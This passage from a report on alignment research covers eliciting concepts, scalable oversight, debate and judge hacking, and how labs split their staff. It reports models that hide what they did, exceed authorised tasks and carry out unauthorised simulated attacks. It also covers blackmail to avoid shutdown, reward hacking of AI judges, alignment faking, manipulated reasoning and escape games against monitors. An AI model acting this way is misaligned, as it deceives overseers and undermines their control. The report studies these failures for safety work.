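The harder dispute is over what lies behind the persona. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so developers only need to make the Assistant good. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and might stop. They don't think the evidence settles the matter. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide its next task.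 When heads meant the task it preferred, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such tests, the base model showed no clear preference. The trained preferences therefore affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. This doesn't fit the strictest version of the operating-system view, but it is far from evidence of a hidden agent.

The evidence favours the reply for brief fine-tuning of current models. It is much weaker for models that have had long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, where training may build new dispositions instead of selecting existing ones.

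#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model showed more of what the company called deceptive behaviour than the previous one had. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

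The published accounts don't establish that the model knew its limits and disregarded them. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse on two unnamed safety evaluations. No account shows whether the model represented an action as forbidden when it took it. It may have done so and gone ahead, or it may have misjudged what the user's instructions allowed.

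Training might also have selected the wrong trait. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Rewards for persistence could select a tendency to carry on through any obstacle, whether it is a software bug or a missing permission. That would resemble the insecure-code result, but this explanation is speculation, and OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause.

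The evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is more direct. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra completed simulated, unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In those runs, the model apparently had the concept of a limit, but the concept did not control its actions. However, the institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected a simulation, in which case it could have sincerely judged the actions harmless.

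A developer with access to the transcripts could test the competing explanations with fairly little effort. It could show a fresh copy of the model a few hundred of the disputed actions, along with the user's original instructions, and ask which ones the user had authorised. If the copy agreed with careful human reviewers, the concept would be present, and the developer should fund training that teaches the model to act on it. If the copy did little better than chance, the developer would need clearer rules and better labels first. Judging a finished transcript is easier than judging one's own next step, so the developer should follow a good score with a second test, using a probe on the activations recorded just before each action.

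## Deciding what better overseers are still needed for

Nearly every test described so far needs someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In a training project, that overseer has four jobs:

1. Supply a first signal, the labels or ratings that show the model which behaviour the developer wants.
2. Check that training selected the intended concept and not a look-alike.
3. Give reward through a long run of reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well.
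4. Find where the labels stop being reliable, so that nobody trains on them or tests against them beyond that point.

If the pointing view is right, the first job needs much less in resources, and the reduction for the other three is smaller. A lead who budgets for oversight as a single item will cut or keep all four together.

### How few labels a first signal needs

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on eight mathematics problems raised one Qwen model's score on a standard benchmark by about 30 points. When that run stopped improving on the eight problems, a run with 2,048 problems was scoring no higher on similar tests.

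That Qwen model had read an extra trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text in pretraining. The Llama models, which had not, memorized the eight problems and needed at least 512 to generalize well. The number of problems also mattered more for Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. In the same two cases, Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles, performance clearly fell once half the reward labels were wrong. The pointing view predicts all of these results.

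The figure of eight understates how many correct answers the method needed, though. The researchers first had each model attempt every problem 16 times and discarded the ones it always or never solved, which requires correct answers for the whole pool. They also cite earlier work in which random rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones, so some of the gain may have little to do with the labels' content. People also still have to supply standards that a model can't guess, like the taste for sun poems.

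### Debate and trained critics

The best-known proposal for making overseers better is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue opposite sides of a question for a fixed number of turns. A weaker judge, human or AI, then picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

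Critic training is a simpler arrangement in which one model gives an answer, a second points out faults in it, and the judge reads both. Developers can reward the critic for being right about the answer, which requires ground truth, or for persuading the judge, which doesn't. A critic rewarded for persuasion may learn to invent faults. Researchers usually compare both methods with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

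Even crude assistance can help overseers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or the people alone. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 debate experiments, as summarized by MATS (a training programme for alignment researchers), AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. But the judges couldn't see the text that the questions were about, so the debaters could help just by quoting it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

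*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Judges had to decide whether a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems were correct. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a team can test both conditions with little effort before building anything.

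Two results from that study matter for a budget. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The improvement came mostly from fewer false positives, where the judge accepts a wrong answer. False positives do more damage in training than false negatives, because they reward bad work rather than only withholding reward from good work.

Human judges may have more to gain from debate than AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85%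 to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. The human improvement is encouraging, but labels with 57.6% accuracy on a two-way choice are still poor. A weighted combination of several people's votes raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Debate may also be the wrong format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The protocol beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but lost by about 3 points with stronger ones. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

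### Where an overseer's judgment gives out

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fails as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to catch or contain a Houdini. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

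1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between replies. Their model of the relationship is flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again once the game holds no further challenge.

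The success rates below assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that made this product largest.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
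| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group by discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is defending the correct answer | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, and nobody played out the whole chain. The models were also following instructions to deceive, which may differ from deception produced by training. The slopes are therefore more useful for planning than the 9.4% figure, which is too uncertain to use in calculations. In Debate on factual questions, judges improved with general ability while debaters' success stayed flat, so a better judge was worth having. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than defenders, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid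 them better.

A team can score overseers of several strengths on increasingly difficult questions from its own task to see where their accuracy approaches chance. Elicitation can suggest where to look, since the labels may be wrong where a strong model's confident answers differ from them, but someone still has to determine which is correct.

### Overseers that share the model's mistakes

Using one model to check another works best if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far this holds in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their similarity score takes how often two models agree, subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently would agree on 82% of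 questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence and, on multiple-choice questions, whether both choose the same wrong answer.

Across 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were more alike, even across developers. AI judges also favoured models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The bias persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

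Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If half of each judge's errors fall in a blind spot they all share, the vote is wrong about 13% of the time, and adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot bring that below 10%.

This is a problem for anyone who accepts the pointing view. The view is plausible because pretraining on human writing gives different models similar concepts, but it could also give them similar misconceptions. If so, a second model is a poor check on whether the first has learned "true" or "widely believed". The second job therefore needs overseers with a different source of evidence, such as experts, experiments, or programs that test the answer. Goel and colleagues found only correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also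 making it worse.

### Reward that has to survive training

A labeller who is wrong once in 10,000 cases will usually look perfect in an affordable test, since a reviewer who checks 500 labels has a 95% chance of finding no error. Reinforcement learning that samples a million outputs would encounter about 100 such errors, even if the model never changed. If the errors are systematic, each mistaken reward makes similar outputs more likely.

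*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit its judge. Wang trained language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using another model's verdict as the reward. With a three-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a one-billion-parameter judge from another model family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. That judge's false-positive rate took about 19 training steps, or some 1,200 answers, to rise halfway from its starting value to 100%.

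Better judges limited the damage. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy stayed at 33%, and across 12 pairings, the judges that best distinguished right answers from wrong at the start were fooled least by the end. True labels raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain. Judge errors therefore don't explain a flat result for the smaller model, though they almost certainly explain the steep falls.

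Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to a remedy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge, and used the true answers only to measure the results. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic, if there was one, received 1 − r.

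Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to include text written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the 2-point higher peak, because a team without ground truth can't tell when to stop training.

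The critic also needed a length limit. Without one, its arguments grew longer and longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the result holds for tasks where correctness is a matter of judgment.

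Work on such tasks suggests that the problem is common. Developers often have a judge score answers against a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares scores from a cheap training judge with those from a judge that costs 20 times as much. During training, the cheap judge's scores kept rising while the expensive judge's peaked and then fell, and on a set of medical questions the gap grew from 29% to as much as 44%. Stronger judges don't fully solve this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained by judges that reason before scoring earned high scores from a stronger judge by producing adversarial outputs, which also inflated their scores on a popular benchmark.

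### Substitutes and complements

For the first job, the two lines of work can be combined. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model debated each question for three turns. Four copies of a smaller model then learned from ground-truth answers to the questions, with the debate transcripts as extra context, and their average predictions were the weak labels used to train the large model. PGR rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on science questions, from 0.51 to 0.69 on BoolQ and from 0.30 to 0.57 on a test of everyday reasoning. Consultancy transcripts did not produce similar gains.

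The gains are smaller when measured in accuracy. On science questions, the small model already scored 90.0% and the ceiling was 93.4%, so the rise in PGR amounts to 1.1 points of accuracy. On a fourth dataset, of human preferences, PGR doubled from 0.35 to 0.70, but every accuracy was between 48.8% and 50.8%, which is about chance. The study is reasonable evidence that better overseers can help elicitation on factual questions, but it provides no evidence about helpfulness or honesty.

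The two kinds of work also overlap in this method. The debaters' arguments carry knowledge from the strong model to the weak one, so this debate elicits what the strong model knows. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes something similar in the other direction, where weak models can improve a stronger model just by criticizing its answers, without having to supply labels.

Overseers may also pass on some knowledge. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong test on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. When the supervisor was wrong but the large model could answer correctly after training on ground truth, the weakly trained model was right 71.9% of the time, which must be elicitation. When the supervisor was right but the large model was still wrong after training on ground truth, the weakly trained model was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge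 that the supervisor had and the large model lacked. Some of those answers were probably luck, since each question had only two possible answers. Still, gains were larger where supervisor and student made different mistakes, so a supervisor's value depends partly on what the student doesn't already know.

#### The case for moving staff away from overseers

There is a limit to what people and weaker models can judge, and each improvement in their judging helps only until the next generation of models. Elicitation should instead work better as models improve, because a more capable model should represent more of the relevant concepts. If eight problems are enough to draw out mathematical ability, a large team devoted to better labels is working on a problem that pretraining has mostly solved.

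One of DeepMind's experiments supports this better than the debate results do. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when they trained it on true labels, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct label. The strong model could learn to recognize the right answer, and the weaker judge was the bottleneck. This suggests that we could read the answer directly from the strong model instead.

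#### The case against

If an elicited concept is used as a reward, reinforcement learning will select for its false positives, as it would with any other judge. The few-label results don't address this, because Rahman and colleagues checked every answer against a fixed key, so clever writing couldn't affect the grading. Anthropic did produce a usable assistant using a reward model trained on a model's own unsupervised labels, but another reward model graded the result.

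The case against moving staff is stronger when supervision serves as a reward, and the case for moving them is stronger when it supplies the first signal. So people who collect labels in bulk or raise average accuracy by a point or two should move. Those who attack reward signals, train critics against a changing model, and supply independent checks should stay until someone shows that an elicited concept remains reliable under long optimization. The main weakness of the case against moving staff is that its cleanest experiments used small or deliberately weak judges. A team whose judge is nearly as capable as the model it trains may have more time before the reward goes wrong.

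### If the pointing view is wholly right

If all four of the view's claims hold for the concept a team cares about, the first job shrinks to providing a few dozen labels and writing down any standard that is merely the developer's choice. The check shrinks to a modest sample for each new model and each later stage of training. The team still has to check, because that is the only way to know that the view holds for this model.

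Better overseers are still needed for almost all of the work of assigning rewards during training. Even if the model has the right concept and training can select it, a probe or reward model may misread that concept on some of the outputs that training produces. A model that already values honesty may not look for exploits, but it will sometimes find one by accident, and the reward will then strengthen whatever led to it. Over long training, this could weaken a disposition that the first few labels had selected correctly.

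Finding the limits of the labels also remains, though a trustworthy elicited concept would make it easier by showing the experts where to look.

### An example: supervising reviews of proofs

A team is training a model to review mathematical proofs. The model accepts or rejects each proof and gives its reasons, and only mathematicians can tell whether the model is right. The figures here are invented. Each label takes a mathematician 90 minutes and costs $150, so the team's $60,000 budget covers 400 labels. The team is worried about the look-alike concept "a referee would believe this proof".

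| Purpose | Labels |
|---|---|
| Training the reviewer | 60 |
| Checking the concept before reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Four checks during reinforcement learning, 40 each | 160 |
| Held back to confirm an alarm | 40 |
| Second opinions on the hardest proofs | 40 |

The team buys the 100 checking labels first, and chooses proofs on which the two concepts give different answers. About 60 of the proofs are polished but wrong, and 40 are clumsy but right. If the model accepts none of the 60, its true error rate on such proofs is probably below 5%. The team could save money by inserting the errors itself, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The team should also be wary of cheap labels from other models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-made correctness labels were often wrong, and that the researchers had to improve the labels on one set of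 olympiad problems before using it.

Next, the team trains on 15 labels, then 30, then 60, and scores each version on the 100 proofs. If accuracy goes 78%, 84%, 86%, another doubling would probably add little, and the team can stop. If it goes 62%, 68%, 74%, each doubling adds 6 points, and reaching 86% would take about 240 labels, which leaves 60 for everything else after the 100 used for checking. In that case, the model is learning the concept from the labels more than using one it already has, and the team should consider paying for a critic to help the experts. If a critic's notes cut the reading time to 45 minutes, the remaining money buys twice as many labels. Experts should still label some proofs without the notes, to see whether the critic is misleading them.

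During reinforcement learning, the team checks whether the reviewer has begun to accept more bad proofs. At each check, experts read 40 proofs that it recently accepted. If 10% of accepted proofs were wrong at the start, an alarm set at eight or more wrong proofs would go off by chance about 4% of the time. It would catch a rise to 30% about 94% of the time, but a rise to 20% only a little more than half the time. Over four checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 16%, so the team holds back 40 labels to repeat the test before it abandons a run.

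The expert checks should be unevenly spaced, with the first one early, because the weakest judges in Wang's experiments failed within a few dozen steps. Between checks, the team can score samples with a more expensive AI judge and bring the next expert check forward if that score starts to fall while the reward rises.

The second opinions show how reliable the experts are. If two mathematicians disagree on 8 of the 40 hardest proofs, and their errors are independent, each is wrong about 11% of the time. A perfect reviewer would score about 89% against one expert's labels. For proofs that hard, the team should stop treating a single expert's verdict as ground truth. It should either pay several experts and use the verdicts they agree on, or leave those proofs out of the reward.

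## How research groups divide their work

The largest alignment groups all do both overseer work and elicitation work, whatever their researchers think of the pointing view. Few publish how many people do each, so any comparison has to rely on team lists, papers and essays by senior staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best documented, because one of its leaders publicly described its plan, headcount and computing budget.

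### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. It gave the team four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. Leike explained the plan to Filan soon afterwards in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team planned to train an AI to do alignment research about as well as a person, establish that people could trust it, and then use it to work on the rest of the problem.

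Aligning the model required ways to train it and independent ways to validate the result. Research on overseers would supply a training signal. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would validate the result, because developers would not train on its findings. A newer group under Collin Burns studied whether models generalize from easy tasks to hard ones. Leike thought this work could help with either training or validation.

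He had changed his mind about generalization. He had originally planned for people with AI assistants to check a random sample of everything the model did, so that the unchecked outputs would resemble the checked ones. He hadn't wanted to rely on a model behaving well in cases unlike its training data, because neural networks generalize badly to such cases and nobody understands well how they do it. By 2023 he thought researchers might learn to predict how models generalize, and Sutskever had also been raising that possibility.

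Leike also made a similar argument to Filan, that a few labels can single out something a model already represents. If a single neuron recorded whether a piece of code was bad, finding it would take a number of labelled examples roughly equal to the logarithm of the number of neurons. He added that models don't really store knowledge this way. He and his colleagues had already used the idea to test overseers. They trained a model to tell good answers from answers with a planted flaw, then asked a copy to write critiques and counted how often it mentioned the flaw. If the model detected the flaw much more often than the copy mentioned it, that would mean the model recognized flaws it didn't report. The test uses elicitation to find out whether an AI assistant is helping its overseer, so it would be hard to assign to only one side of a budget.

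OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, including orders it had already placed. Leike thought this might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. The team had about 20 people, and he didn't expect it to grow beyond 100 within the four years. More than 100 other people at the company, and perhaps several hundred, were improving the alignment of its products, so the team was at most a sixth of OpenAI's alignment staff. It needed so much computing power because it was betting on methods that improve with more of it, such as automated interpretability. The $10 million grants programme followed later that year.

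OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever left the company. Leike said at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, so the 20% figure doesn't reliably show how much its researchers received. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI by the end of 2025.

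### Anthropic

Leike moved to Anthropic and was leading its Scalable Alignment team by late 2025. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company, including interpretability, character and alignment stress-testing, but gives no headcounts. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the interpretability team aims to "discover and understand how large language models work internally". Anthropic's researchers ran two of the most direct tests of the pointing view, the label-free elicitation study of 2025 and the automated weak-to-strong study of 2026.

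Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one model puts the model under test into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Another model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available, and Anthropic's models improved greatly on it between May and November 2025. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. However, when Anthropic removed a dataset that had caused much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, the model became less misaligned as well as less aware of being tested.

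He stresses above all that simple interventions work. Anthropic used some written examples, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic reward data to train against "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. The rate of this behaviour fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He notes that it would also be fairly easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude. Both points fit the pointing view, since a modest amount of training seems able to select either disposition. But Anthropic measured the same kind of behaviour it had trained against, and the experiments on conditional misalignment show how a trait can survive in contexts the usual tests leave out.

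Leike is less positive about overseer work. His team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason don't help on them. If he is right, the choice of tasks may explain the result better than any weakness in the methods. Tasks are easy to label when a quick judgment is good enough, and a better overseer helps least on those tasks. This result is a poor reason to close an oversight team before it has tried tasks where experts need hours to reach a verdict.

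Leike also points out that scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and unsupervised elicitation can all use PGR as a score. This suits them to AI agents, which need something to optimize, and they may attract effort for that reason alone. AI tools already affect how managers value staff. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep access to AI tools.

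A reader of the essay objected that automating research could remove a safeguard of science. Independent groups make different mistakes and correct each other, whereas copies of one model are likely to share theirs. Every long task also involves judgment calls throughout, including how to structure the code and which results to plot, so nobody could check them all separately. The similarity that Goel and colleagues measured between capable models supports the claim about shared mistakes. If the objection is right, a group that automates its elicitation research needs more independent checking than before.

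#### Hubinger's case for harder problems ahead

Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing team at the same company, gives a more pessimistic forecast in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues. He agrees that current models are fairly well aligned. His explanation is also close to the pointing view, since he thinks relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning bring out a persona the base model already has.

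He expects this to change when developers train models heavily on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. These tasks reward a model for acquiring resources and influence. Enough of this training would produce a coherent agent with long-term goals, and most such agents would pretend to be aligned to keep those goals. Once a model is pretending, training no longer corrects its goals, because its outputs earn the same reward whatever those goals are.

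At the start of 2024, he gave this path a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 10–15% to the accidental selection of a misaligned persona and 5–10% to misalignment from pretraining alone, an estimate he has since lowered to 1–5%. He acknowledges that developers haven't really encountered the problem he fears most yet, so the step from long tasks to a coherent agent is a prediction. Whether the agent's goals would differ from the developer's depends on what the training rewards.

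Hubinger names nine research areas, including interpretability and scalable oversight. He values interpretability because a more capable model can act better during a test but may be no better at keeping thoughts about the test out of its activations. That argument depends on developers not training against what they read in the activations, since this could teach the model to hide its thoughts. He wants overseers who can improve without ground truth, because people won't be able to supply it on the hardest tasks.

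One of Hubinger's proposals would put a concept into a model before pointing at it. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about a character that exploits the flaws of reward models. Training on some of that character's traits then brought out the others too. Hubinger suggests doing the same with good traits, by describing all of them to the model and then training on the ones that are easiest to check. This could partly answer Bostock's objection that no pretraining corpus contains a kind superintelligence, though somebody would still have to write a good description of one.

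### OpenAI's position in 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist described the company's current approach in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which distinguishes two kinds of alignment training. In one, a judge, usually an AI, rewards the model for behaviour that follows a written specification. In the other, developers use what the model learned in pretraining, for example by focusing it on an aligned persona. The first depends on the overseer, and the second puts the pointing view into practice.

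Pachocki thinks both approaches are useful but unreliable. The first works well on average, but it depends on how many situations the judge has covered. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that should have followed from the same values. The second can fail under heavy further training, because a model whose reasoning starts out aligned may learn to bend that reasoning when it has to reach a very hard goal. Pachocki believes that a competitor's model probably did this in recent security incidents, but he offers no transcripts, so this is an informed opinion.

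Pachocki says that OpenAI invests heavily in both approaches and in those between them, but he doesn't give proportions. He argues that testing whether alignment training has worked may currently matter more than the training methods themselves. For this testing, OpenAI has focused mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or model reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Monitoring is overseer work because it helps someone judge the model, but it also relies on the model revealing what it represents, which is the aim of elicitation.

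Monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without writing it down. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that training monitors to read activations as well will help. OpenAI may move towards elicitation because it trusts written outputs less, even though Pachocki doubts that persona selection will survive long training.

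Pachocki also expects an automated AI researcher to help, as the Superalignment team did three years earlier. The LessWrong commentary *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us* concludes that his plan ultimately depends on one.

OpenAI's organization chart gives little indication of how the work is divided, because work can continue under another name after a team closes, or stop while a team keeps its name. In late 2025 the company had teams for interpretability, safety oversight and pretraining safety, among others. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that in February 2026 the company closed a team whose stated purpose was to keep its systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and gave the members other roles.

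### DeepMind, the UK institute, ARC and MIRI

Google DeepMind openly spreads its work across several approaches, with teams for amplified oversight (its term for AI help with human judgment), interpretability, and automated alignment research. Its public agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treats amplified oversight as one of the main ways to build an aligned model and gives interpretability a supporting role.

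DeepMind's published work suggests the opposite order, though a year's papers from one company can easily give the wrong impression of what its staff work on. Arb Research lists 14 outputs from DeepMind between late 2024 and late 2025. Judging by their titles, five are about the internals of models, including one that reports negative results for sparse autoencoders, and only one or two are about supplying better reward. The list omits a paper on a new debate protocol that Jonah Brown-Cohen of DeepMind wrote with Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, though the survey includes it elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues' experiment on debate training came out the following year.

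The UK institute's alignment team concentrates on debate and on what Arb Research calls asymptotic guarantees. The researchers try to prove that a training process would meet a specification given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Arb Research estimates that this work takes five to ten full-time staff. One of the team's papers deals with systematic human errors in oversight, which extra labels can't remove. Others at the institute study activations, for instance to detect models that deliberately do badly on tests. A government body that doesn't train frontier models has good reason to prefer theory and testing, since neither requires running a company's training process.

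ARC is harder to place. It wrote the report on the human simulator and accepts only training methods that would work in the worst case, and the pointing view is too optimistic to rely on by that standard. Its researchers nevertheless still study the inside of models. They now work on "heuristic explanations", which would let them predict a network's outputs from its structure at least as accurately as by running it many times. One reason to want this is that a test of practical size will usually miss very rare failures. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people work on this agenda.

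MIRI now does little of either kind of work. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because its leaders thought the alignment field was very unlikely to solve the problem in time. An organization that believes this has better uses for its next hire than work on overseers or elicitation.

### What the field-wide figures show

Arb Research covered the year to 30 November 2025 and sorted about 800 links into research agendas. The table shows the agendas closest to the two kinds of work. Arb Research doesn't use the labels in the second column, and some of the assignments are debatable.

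| Agenda | Kind of work | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Mixed, mostly product training | Over 500 | 18 |
| Debate | Overseer | No estimate | 6 |
| AIs supervising AIs | Overseer | 1–10 | 8 |
| Quality of human preference data | Overseer | 20–50 | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Elicitation | 2–20 | 4 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Elicitation | 20–40 | 9 |
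| Monitoring concepts | Elicitation | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering | Elicitation | 20–100 | 15 |
| Sparse coding | Elicitation | 50–100 | 44 |

Iterative alignment means improving a model by training on its outputs, as post-training teams at AI companies do. Activation engineering steers a model by changing its activations directly, and sparse coding includes work on sparse autoencoders.

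The elicitation rows list 83 outputs and the overseer rows 19, a ratio of more than four to one. Sparse coding accounts for over half of the 83, and without it the ratio is about two to one. Taken at face value, these counts would mean the field had already moved towards elicitation by 2025.

The largest row, iterative alignment, suggests the opposite. Much of this work consists of collecting ratings and improving reward models, which is overseer work done for products and seldom published. If only one in ten of the 500 people in that row mainly improved judgments, that would be 50 people, close to the upper estimate for the two overseer rows that have staff figures. Arb Research says this agenda assumes, among other things, that models learn a "fundamentally humanish ontology", meaning that they divide up the world roughly as people do. So the largest group of staff relies on something close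 to the pointing view but does little research on whether it is true.

#### What the counts leave out

Papers can appear under several agendas, and OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appears under four. Some papers are listed in surprising places. Of the four papers under weak-to-strong generalization, one measures how oversight fails, another measures how similar AI judges are, and a third uses debate to improve the weak labels but is missing from the debate list. Anthropic's label-free elicitation study appears under iterative alignment and synthetic data, but not under either of the agendas it most resembles. Moving these papers would hardly change the totals, but it would leave only one of the four under weak-to-strong generalization, so the count for any single agenda is unreliable.

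Counting outputs also gives each one equal weight, regardless of the effort involved. A variation on a sparse autoencoder might take two students a few months on an open model, while a trial of label-free training on a production system needs a company's staff and computing power. Staff estimates reflect this difference better, but the highest estimate for weak-to-strong generalization is ten times the lowest. The elicitation rows add up to 142 to 360 people, some of whom may be counted more than once.

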